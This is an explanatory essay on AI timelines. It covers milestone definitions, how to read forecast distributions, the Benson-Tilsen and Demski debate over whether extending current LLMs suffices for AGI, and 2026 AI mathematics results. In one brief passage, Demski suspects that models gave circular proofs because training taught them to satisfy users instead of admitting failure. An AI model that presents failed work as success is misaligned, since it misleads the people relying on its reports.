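# How to form and act on views about AI timelines when the arguments are incomplete

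## What is a view on AI timelines, and when is it defensible?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of capability or effect. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people who rely on such a forecast never write it down. Someone who plans a ten-year research programme, begins a doctorate this autumn or drafts a law that takes effect in 2028 is assuming something about how much time is left before AI reaches that level.

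The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted fast. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people with "short timelines" expected AGI in ten or twenty years, and people with "long timelines" saw no sign of it within thirty. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recalls this in *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026. He adds that many staunch defenders of long timelines now say ten or twenty years themselves.

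A timeline should be stated as a probability distribution over when a particular milestone will be reached. It gives the probability of reaching that milestone by 2028, by 2030, and so on, with some probability left for much later or never. Most comparisons between forecasters go wrong because they overlook differences in which milestone is being forecast.

### The milestone

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the *automated coder* milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which the group treats as AGI, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines AGI in economic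 terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*).

*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences. In *AI Timelines*, written in 2021 when he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky used the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Ord defines it more precisely, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that threshold because most plans need to have produced results by then.

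The same person can give different dates for different milestones. Patel (2026), a podcaster, expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, but says "by 2030" for AI that matches the best experts in every field (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The gap can be much wider when the milestone is an economic effect. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that a new superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate who is the strongest applicant for any entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. He guesses at a further lag of anywhere from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, so two people who agree on everything technical could name dates two decades apart.

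The boundaries of AGI are blurry too. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but grants that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for even though they can't name the step at which they enter it.

A forecast also rests on an assumption, often unstated, about whether governments or companies will slow AI development. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters were assuming that they did not. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Other things equal, a forecast of that kind will give earlier dates than a forecast of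 what will actually happen, and a reader who compares the two should say so.

### Reading one distribution

Kokotajlo publishes his whole distribution, which makes it a good one to learn on. In the version that Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces, the milestone is TED-AI. The single most likely year, the peak, is 2028. The chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. The 80% interval, which cuts off the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Kokotajlo's dates have moved since, so these figures are for practice.)

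The year 2028 can be the most likely one even though the event probably will not have happened by then, because the curve climbs steeply to 2028 and then falls slowly over decades. Each later year is less likely than 2028, but there are so many of them that their chances add up to 73%.

Ord also divides the same curve by US presidential terms. It puts 28% in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If January 2029 comes without TED-AI, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime, 72% of his original probability remains, so the chance of arrival during the next term becomes 0.35 / 0.72, or about 49%. His new median falls where the original curve reaches 64% (28% plus half of 72%), shortly after January 2033. An uneventful 2028 would therefore move his median two or three years later, but would not refute the forecast.

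The same division gives the yearly chance, the probability of arrival in a given year if it has not happened already. This averages roughly 11% over what was left of the current term, 15% over the next and 10% over the one after. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a common reason to expect this late decline, which is that spending on computing power probably cannot keep growing at its present rate much past 2030.

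The peak, the median and the interval leave very different impressions of the same curve. Someone who hears the peak, 2028, takes it for a prediction, though the curve's author thinks arrival by then is unlikely. Ord complains that someone who hears the median, "four years", will understand something like three to five years, and miss both the one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year and the one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond twenty-five. The interval makes the forecast sound too vague. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing it and concluding that the forecaster has no idea, which he calls a pretty good summary, though he concedes that it undersells the curve. I think it does so by a lot, because someone who puts 63% on arrival before January 2033 is making quite a definite claim, and a government that believed it would behave differently.

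Newspapers have already confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving soon. The title gave the year they considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared that year with newer figures based on medians, and reported a delay. The forecasts had moved later, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the like-for-like comparison, in which Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

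### Where forecasters stand now

One of the shorter forecasts came in November 2026 from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a one-in-three chance that, absent any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, as relayed by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, about 20%, to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's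 *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median of 2050, given arrival before 2100, for systems that surpass the top tenth of professionals in non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) sets out that definition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

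Only Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures for 2029 answer the same question.

### Why nobody has a complete argument

Anyone making a complete argument for a date would have to list the abilities that suffice for the milestone, show how far today's systems are from each one and how fast that distance is shrinking, and establish that money, chips, data and political permission will last until systems have all those abilities. Nobody can supply the list or say how far today's systems are from completing it.

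There is no agreed theory of what general intelligence requires. In Wiblin's interview, Ord allows that AI research may be mostly hill-climbing, in which researchers make small changes and keep whatever helps. Progress could then be explosive once AI does this work. Or research may depend on rare ideas like those that founded the study of neural networks, which current systems have not shown they can produce. Without a theory to settle which is true, people can interpret the same fact in opposite ways. For example, AI learned to answer graduate-level science questions before it learned to assemble furniture. This looks like near-completion to anyone who thinks reasoning is the hard part, but like a modest start to anyone who agrees with the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that a one-year-old's perception and movement are harder for a machine than expert checkers.

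Karnofsky compared forecasting AGI to election forecasting more than to academic political science. The comparison fits the kind of judgement involved, but it makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. An election forecaster with a bad method finds out every few years, but no one can test a method for predicting when AGI will arrive against previous arrivals. Karnofsky also pointed out that the question has no field of its own, that the relevant knowledge is spread across AI, neuroscience, growth economics and history, and that no credential makes anyone an expert on all of it.

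It is also unclear how far AI has left to go. AI systems go from poor to near-perfect on one benchmark after another, but Ord points out that this doesn't show how many benchmarks are still to come. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Mathematicians once spent roughly half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took that over, and software later took over much of the algebra, but plenty of mathematics remained.

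The most popular measure has the same problem. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon has been doubling every few months, and people infer that AGI is a few years off. That inference requires knowing the task length at which a system counts as AGI, and Ord says nobody knows it. The AI Futures Project, whose original model relied on this measure, concedes that it is unclear what horizon corresponds even to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

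Arguments for long timelines have the same gap. The fact that today's systems still cannot do X implies a late date only if X will take a long time to achieve, and no theory shows that it will, either.

### What one can still ask for

The reasons for a view on timelines will therefore never be enough to imply it. People also ask whether the forecaster has been right before and whether the view is fit to act on, often without noticing that these are different questions from whether the reasons imply the view.

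Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have done pretty well. This track record is decent evidence about whose near-term forecasts to trust, but weak evidence about AGI, because predicting eighteen months of progress short of AGI doesn't show that a forecaster knows what reaching AGI requires.

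Whether a view is fit to act on is a separate question. Ord gives the example of a mayor whose experts disagree about whether the local volcano could erupt within a year or won't erupt for at least ten. The mayor can't prove either view, but the town still needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption is early and earthworks in case it is late. The mayor may not pick a date because it suits the budget. A probability distribution over eruption dates is good enough for this kind of planning, even if nobody can derive it from first principles. A single date is a poor basis for planning, even if it turns out to be right.

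There is a good case for investigating AI timelines and making some preparations before a mature field of experts exists, though many people will object to acting on anything so loosely founded. They will say that the people who discuss timelines are few, alike and insular, and that the charts may be a story this group tells about its own importance. Karnofsky had some sympathy with this objection and agreed outright about the insularity, but he rejected waiting for a consensus. He argued that AI may arrive first, that critics seriously rebut an argument only once people take it seriously, and that anyone who ignores every claim that lacks a robust consensus will never be early to anything. These reasons don't support any particular probability, including his own.

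### A working standard

A view on AI timelines can reasonably be called defensible if its holder can name the milestone, state the premises and admit which are missing, give probabilities that are consistent with each other, and say what evidence would change those probabilities.

Surprisingly many public forecasts don't clearly define the milestone they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich is more accountable than most, since he grades himself every year (he counted two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong), but Lee asks how anyone will grade this one. By the standard of the *Nature* piece, AGI already existed when Benaich made the prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took a similarly loose prediction,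 defined it so that it could turn out false, described what would have to happen along the way, and put a probability on it.

Forecasters who doubt their model have to adjust their forecast to reflect those doubts, not just list them. In April 2025, the model used by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, in December 2028. Lifland gave 2030 as his own median, partly because the model might be flawed or missing something, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

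Coherence is mostly arithmetic. The probability that a milestone is reached by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, and a milestone that includes another cannot be more likely than the one it includes. Someone who gives a 60% chance to AI matching the best experts in every field by 2030 must give at least a 60% chance to AI matching the best AI researchers by then. This is easy to get wrong when the two numbers come up in different conversations.

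Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and that watching AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answer helped change his mind. Ord describes evidence that would point the other way. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he says, that may be a sign that better algorithms alone will not produce it.

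This standard requires much less than proof. In March 2026, Kokotajlo and Ord could both meet it with medians eight years apart for fairly similar milestones. But it requires more than intuition, because "obviously next year" and "obviously not in our lifetimes" both fail it when they have no support that anyone could check. Someone who reasons carefully from false premises could also meet it, but they would have to write those premises down, so other people could find the false ones.

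## Could small extensions of current architectures reach AGI?

Without a list of the abilities that AGI requires, most people reason from the abilities AI already has. AI has improved enormously in a few years, so they infer that a little more of the same might be enough to reach AGI. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as "the same", because AI companies have already changed their approach twice.

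The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which companies first train to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added a stage in which the model learns to give answers that human raters prefer. In September 2024 it added another, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, then learns from the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. If "architecture" covers network design, training methods, data and code, it includes all of these stages. Each addition left the basic network unchanged but raised the limit on what a model could learn, so it could be called either a small extension or a new idea. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether small extensions will be enough to reach AGI.

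Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski (2025) debated the question in writing over several weeks in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Both work on AI safety, both want AGI research stopped, and they agree about most of the shortcomings of the LLMs of the time. Yet Demski had put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 60%, and Benson-Tilsen puts it at about 1%. They use "AGI" for a higher milestone than usual, a general intelligence that can keep improving itself quickly and without obvious limit. Demski prefers to call this superintelligence.

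### The argument and its missing premise

Benson-Tilsen wrote out the reasoning that he thinks lies behind confident short timelines. Slightly reworded, and with the gap marked, it runs:

1. AI systems now do many tasks that they could not do a few years ago.
2. They may still do much worse on tasks that call for real novelty or creativity.
3. (Missing premise.)
4. Therefore the research now under way will very soon produce architectures that succeed on novel and creative tasks.

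He suggests three claims that people may have in mind for the gap:

- AI has been succeeding at more and more novel tasks, and this trend will continue.
- AI does not need to be creative, because uncreative AI can help human researchers reach creative AI within a couple of years.
- Step 2 is false, and current AI is already fully creative.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Rising benchmark scores support a trend in novelty only if the newly solved tasks are more novel, rather than just longer or more obscure. An argument that relies on AI helping human researchers depends much more on which part of their research is slow. Switching between the claims mid-argument can make the conclusion look better supported than it is by any one of them. Benson-Tilsen kept asking Demski to choose, and Demski relied partly on growing creativity and partly on faster research. A date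 of 2030 also requires the remaining pieces to arrive before growth in computing power slows, and Demski expects that slowdown around 2030.

Demski's opening argument was simpler. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a secondary-school pupil in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski agreed that this defeats the argument as he had put it, though people still make it all the time.

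### The case that ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen's own view is that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. A piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by accident, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by accident, so before we look at any evidence, AGI is probably a long way off. He sees no strong evidence that we now have all or most of the ideas. He concludes that we know fairly little about the date, so our forecast should be spread over a long period, leaning somewhat earlier because of recent progress.

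Most people will find the first step easy to accept. Demski accepts it, though he expects the ideas to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does. Benson-Tilsen supports the step with evolution, which searched for a very long time and selected changes to the brain by their effects over a whole life, so even a change that helps only after twenty years of learning could be selected. AI training mostly rewards short tasks with clear scores, and researchers choose their methods based on small training runs. He expects this to produce systems that are very strong on short, scorable tasks and oddly weak elsewhere, and Demski agrees.

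People disagree about whether there is evidence that we already have most of the ideas needed for AGI. The ability of LLMs to discuss almost anything looks like strong evidence. In a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that people rightly conclude from this ability that LLMs are more generally intelligent than they had expected, but should also conclude that conversation needs less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update". When a person speaks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can safely infer that they have a feel for the objects and could recognise them in an unfamiliar setting. We can't safely infer the same about an LLM, because it can learn to produce the sentences without the feel.

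The argument for the missing update is sound, but it doesn't show how large the update should be. Fluent conversation would very strongly favour the view that we are close to AGI if only a nearly general intelligence could manage it. Once we learn that a less general system can manage it too, it still favours that view, but less strongly. Demski accepts that an update was missing but makes a different one. In 2016 he gave even odds that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was the right approach to AGI, and he was still surprised by what followed. He was most surprised by how much progress came from making the same systems bigger, so he now puts less weight on rare, deep insights.

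Benson-Tilsen calls what the models lack "originariness". A person has an idea originarily if the idea starts with them, even if someone else had it first. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas an LLM picks up the concept from people who already have it. His claim is about an ability that nearly every child has, which answers a commenter's objection that hardly any humans advance the frontier of knowledge either.

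### "We just need X"

Many arguments for short timelines have the form "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning, self-play or AI that does AI research. Benson-Tilsen raised two objections to these arguments in a 2023 essay. First, failing to see an obstacle is different from having a design that would work. Second, the X that researchers can build is usually a much more limited version of the X that AGI would need. For example, AI already has self-play in one sense, since AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of itself. But children learn through a far richer kind of play, and we can infer little from AlphaZero's success about how soon anyone will reproduce it.

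Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that things that grow often succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders, for example, improved their herds for centuries without understanding what went on inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among creatures that evolution has already optimised, while AI researchers have no comparable starting point.

Human writing might be the comparable thing, since it records an enormous amount of thinking, and training on it might recover the methods along with the conclusions. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would change his mind if it were true, but he doubts it because mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts, the partial ideas and the small habits by which they drop a bad line of thought. A few, such as George Pólya, wrote about how they think, but even they could see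 only part of it. Demski said this was probably a crux for both of them. He expects training on checkable problems to supply what the writing omits. He argues that to keep getting better at proving theorems, a model will at some stage have to invent new abstractions while it reasons, and that training will reward it for doing so.

Demski's answer deserves more weight than Benson-Tilsen gave it. If models learned only from human text, the lack of a written record of how people make discoveries would be a serious obstacle. But a model that also learns from its own successful attempts can acquire habits that no human wrote down. Whether those habits ever amount to new concepts is an empirical question, and some evidence on it has appeared in 2026.

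A related argument is based on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. As Benson-Tilsen says, someone still has to find the general methods, so it is a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that ideas no longer matter. With so many people trying, somebody may well find them, but that is a forecast about how fast people will make discoveries, not evidence that they have nothing left to discover.

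### Would bridges have looked remote?

Demski objected to the step from "ideas are needed" to "AGI is probably a long way off", because bridges need ideas too and the same reasoning would have implied that they were a long way off. A commenter replied that at most times when there were no bridges, they were. Demski answered that simple bridges were easy and useful for as long as there were people, so the result depends on the starting point. If we start from inert matter, almost everything in the modern world looks absurdly improbable. To estimate how far off AGI is, we have to take into account that our planet already has intelligent life, an industrial economy, computers and thousands of people trying to build AGI.

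Benson-Tilsen then restated the point in terms of people. Someone who has beams and wants to build a bridge still has to know something about loads. That version survives the objection, but it is much less informative about dates, because how long the builders need depends on how much they already know. Demski thinks today's researchers resemble an architect who piles up so many beams that the heap pokes out of the water and a car can technically get across. Benson-Tilsen says that heap would collapse under the first truck, and thinks the researchers resemble people with no intuitive grasp of gravity.

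The bridge comparison can't establish that AGI is far away, but it does put a burden of proof on anyone who says that AGI is near, because forecasting "a few years" implies some knowledge of how much is left to work out. Benson-Tilsen would want to have seen a proof of concept for the core elements. The two of them disagreed throughout about whether LLMs are that proof of concept.

### How far could the present recipe go?

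Demski's positive case begins with the changes in training methods. A model that only imitates human writing can at best do what humans have written a lot about. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as a better answer. Training on checkable problems raises it further, to whatever a computer can grade, including answers that no human could have produced. Demski takes this as evidence that the companies aren't committed to one method and will find another when the current one stops producing improvements.

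That is good evidence against a plateau at the limits of any single method, but weaker evidence for AGI by 2030. At one major change every two years, Demski himself counts only one or two more before AI assistants start to speed up research appreciably, and nobody knows whether two are enough. Benson-Tilsen compares this to horse-drawn carriages, where the number of horses doubled from one to two to four to eight. Vehicles did go on to pull far heavier loads, but because people kept finding new technologies rather than adding horses, and nobody could have told from the early doublings how many new technologies it would take.

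Demski next asks what an LLM could do if it combined everything humans know and drew every conclusion that follows. He calls this the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. Such a system would answer questions better than any expert, perhaps without any of the creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind. It could do even more if it also inferred patterns from examples. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which an LLM was given only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model attached a label to concepts it already had.

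A commenter noticed that the deductive closure is far too large. The axioms of set theory alone imply more theorems than any machine could list, including the answers to famous open problems. Demski conceded that he should have limited the computation. With a limit, the ceiling depends on how well the system searches among the possible conclusions, and good judgement about where to search is a large part of what people mean by creativity. The ceiling is probably still high, but that no longer shows the models can do without creativity.

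Mateusz Bagiński raised another objection in the live discussion before the written debate. He said that Demski was playing whack-a-mole, since he could suggest a fix for every shortcoming that someone named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that this is deadly only in AI safety, where the first missed problem could kill everyone. Companies trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Bagiński accepted this for the long run but pointed out that the forecast was for 2030. That limits the time for retries, and if all the failures have a common cause, fixing them one by one may never remove it. His reply seems right. Unlimited retries are a good reason to expect AGI eventually, but predicting a date also requires some estimate of how many problems remain and how fast researchers fix them.

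Demski's remaining argument is meant to work even if AI never has an original thought. He says AI research has long had too few people to implement its ideas. A professor may have a vision that takes generations of graduate students thirty years to implement. If AI cuts that to a few weeks, researchers can try every idea they never had time for and learn from the results.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up whatever the companies are doing, but thinks it is unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that counts, and that a researcher with ten times the spare time doesn't have ten times as many. Demski asked why the remaining ideas would be that rare. He argued that a few improvements can often make an ordinary algorithm ten or a hundred times faster, and that researchers can test changes to an AI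 system quickly. Benson-Tilsen had appealed to the history of ideas, and neither produced data.

A commenter brought up Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which provides a small amount of evidence. It uses LLMs to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and keeps the best. It found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and it sped up some basic routines used to train Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Demski and Benson-Tilsen both found this unsurprising. AlphaEvolve confirms that AI can contribute to its own development where a computer can score the result, but a 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion.

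### Continual learning and data efficiency

People often say that LLMs lack continual learning. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends. It can use information from a conversation while the conversation lasts, but it retains nothing afterwards. A commenter called Noosphere89 argued that this explains most of the failures Benson-Tilsen complained about. People reach large insights by remembering small ones and building on them, whereas an LLM loses each small gain and starts again. On this view the gap is real but narrow, and researchers could plausibly close it by the 2030s.

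Benson-Tilsen dismissed this as another "we just need X". He had already said that an LLM which went on training forever in the present manner would still not form and reshape concepts as people do. Demski was sceptical too, which is more telling because he was defending the shorter timeline. More training after release seemed to him much like more training before it, which had brought only modest gains on this kind of problem. He thought the need was for *better* learning, meaning broader lessons from fewer examples. (An agent that cannot remember last week is a poor employee all the same, so continual learning may matter a great deal for the economic milestones without settling anything about originality.)

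There is some experimental evidence on data efficiency. LLMs are trained on vastly more text than any person reads, and one possible explanation for why they need it is that they memorise many separate cases where a human learns one rule. If the network couldn't learn the rule, it should do badly when trained on only as much text as a person encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on human-sized amounts of language, tested roughly this. With some changes to the network and repeated passes over the same text, entries reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

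Benson-Tilsen responded that the small-data models do much worse, and asked what the point was. Demski answered that his own earlier view had implied that even this was impossible. Contestants on small budgets had managed it, and he thought a well-funded effort might reach the level of GPT-4. The result refutes the claim that such networks can't learn language from human-sized data. It doesn't show that they can learn *most* of what an educated adult knows from that much data, and GPT-2, by Demski's own reckoning, wrote like a middle-school student. Companies have had little reason to find out whether they can, since text was cheap, and the large gap today may partly reflect that.

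### From the arguments to the numbers

Demski put the probability of AGI arriving by around 2030 at 60%, then 50%, and by the end about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030. When a misremembered figure came up in the comments, he said he had repeatedly estimated around 1% or 0.5%. He would disagree with an estimate of 15% but wouldn't find it strange, while estimates above 50% baffled him.

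Demski's estimate fell to 30% when he considered the coming years step by step. He concluded that an intelligence explosion before 2030 would require AI assistants capable of major innovation, produced either by one or two further changes of training method or by scaling alone before the money runs short. He had already said he would not go above 10% if nothing changed except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold by July 2030. Most of the 30% therefore depends on the next one or two changes being big enough. He gives reasons to think they could be, but none of them yields a number.

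Demski also admits that his median for superintelligence tends to be decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. Some of the drop from 50% to 30% may just be the effect of weeks of correspondence with Benson-Tilsen.

Benson-Tilsen's 1% is too low for someone who claims to be uninformed. In 2023 he put his median for AGI at about 2075, with a 3% to 10% chance in the first ten to fifteen years, and he later wrote that he still basically thought all of it. If AGI had the same chance of arriving in every year, a median fifty years away would mean a yearly chance of 1.4% and a chance of about 7% over five years, several times his 1%.

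He can get a lower figure by assuming that researchers have to find several ideas one after another, and he did suggest modelling the date that way. For example, if three ideas are missing and each takes about nineteen years on average to find, the median is again about fifty years, but the chance of finding all three within five years is only 0.3%. If just one equally hard idea is missing, the chance is 23%. So someone who gives a 10% chance to one idea being missing and 90% to three should put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 2.6%, and anyone less sure that three are missing should put it higher.

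An estimate of 1% or less thus requires high confidence that several hard ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen argued only that nobody has shown that we have them, which doesn't justify that confidence. He may have other reasons for it, such as his long reflection on how people think creatively, but he says he finds those reasons hard to convey.

The exchange did settle that the argument from school grades doesn't work, and that a lack of visible obstacles doesn't show AGI to be close. The two agreed that it matters a great deal whether near-term training can reach the essential methods of thought. They never agreed on what "creative" means or on what the function-guessing experiment showed. At the end, Benson-Tilsen said he still couldn't state the case for 30% in a way Demski would recognise as his own.

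### The evidence from mathematics in 2026

During the debate Demski asked for concrete predictions. Benson-Tilsen gave three things that LLMs probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human colleagues;
- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data.

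At that time, Demski found that LLMs explained textbook category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes as soon as he asked for something slightly new. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one that assumed what it set out to prove. Newer models still made this error, but it was harder to spot. He suspected that it came partly from training models to satisfy the user even when they should have admitted failure.

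That description became badly out of date within about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and attributed it to an internal AI system. Whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for roughly ninety years, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the proof shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as a massive result. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says the model needed about 88 hours, plus 17 for verification and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

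On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

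OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and Mint adds that OpenAI revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results will prove correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to judge whether the assumptions are the right ones and whether the result matters.

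Benson-Tilsen had already considered a milder version of the question of whether these results refute the prediction about mathematical concepts. After AI systems solved two of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a reader asked him whether this had changed his mind. He replied that it had changed very little, because proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a concept that other mathematicians then want to use. He had long expected AI to do impressive things in the "algebraic" parts of mathematics, where the concepts already exist and the work consists of manipulating them. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from LLMs' reasoning and building theories on them.

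Demski had warned about this kind of reply, saying that it is easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. That criticism doesn't quite apply to Benson-Tilsen, who wrote down his prediction about concepts before any of these results existed and did not change it to fit them. But he also said that even a run of useful new concepts might not impress him much if some such concepts turned out to be easy to find. That qualification makes it hard to say what would count against his view.

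Mathematicians' comments on the manuscripts support both sides. A proof can give others a new concept only if they can understand it. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found one of his own favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But poor writing can hide a good idea, and nobody has had long to study the manuscripts. Infobae, however, reports that several mathematicians suspect the model poses its own problems. Some of the questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, and these mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If they are right, the model is doing a part of mathematics much closer to what Benson-Tilsen said LLMs would not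 do. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

It is also unclear how much of the work the model did itself. OpenAI says that nearly every October result came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the problems that the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants it to publish the failed problems, which would show the limits of the model's ability.

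The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that mathematicians were trading rumours about it before the announcement. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models. The article also notes that no evidence shows that the model was trained on their private work. The dispute matters here because Benson-Tilsen's view allows for a model that works out a proof from a central idea supplied by people, but would be much harder to defend if the model found that idea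 itself.

His prediction about science is harder to judge because he didn't say what "on their own" excludes. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem and ran a large swarm of agents on it, at a reported cost of millions of dollars. A strict reader could call that assisted work, but a human mathematician would still get credit for solving a problem that a supervisor had suggested.

Overall, the 2026 results favour Demski. He expected the LLMs of 2027 to do many of the things that make a bright doctoral student interesting, and in mathematics they seem to have got there early. The results are strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, because he expected striking feats wherever problems are algebraic enough, though few people would have guessed in 2025 that so much open mathematics was of that kind.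 He admitted that he couldn't reliably tell in advance how algebraic a given problem is. Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so the results don't show that the same training would work as well in research where nobody can score an answer quickly.

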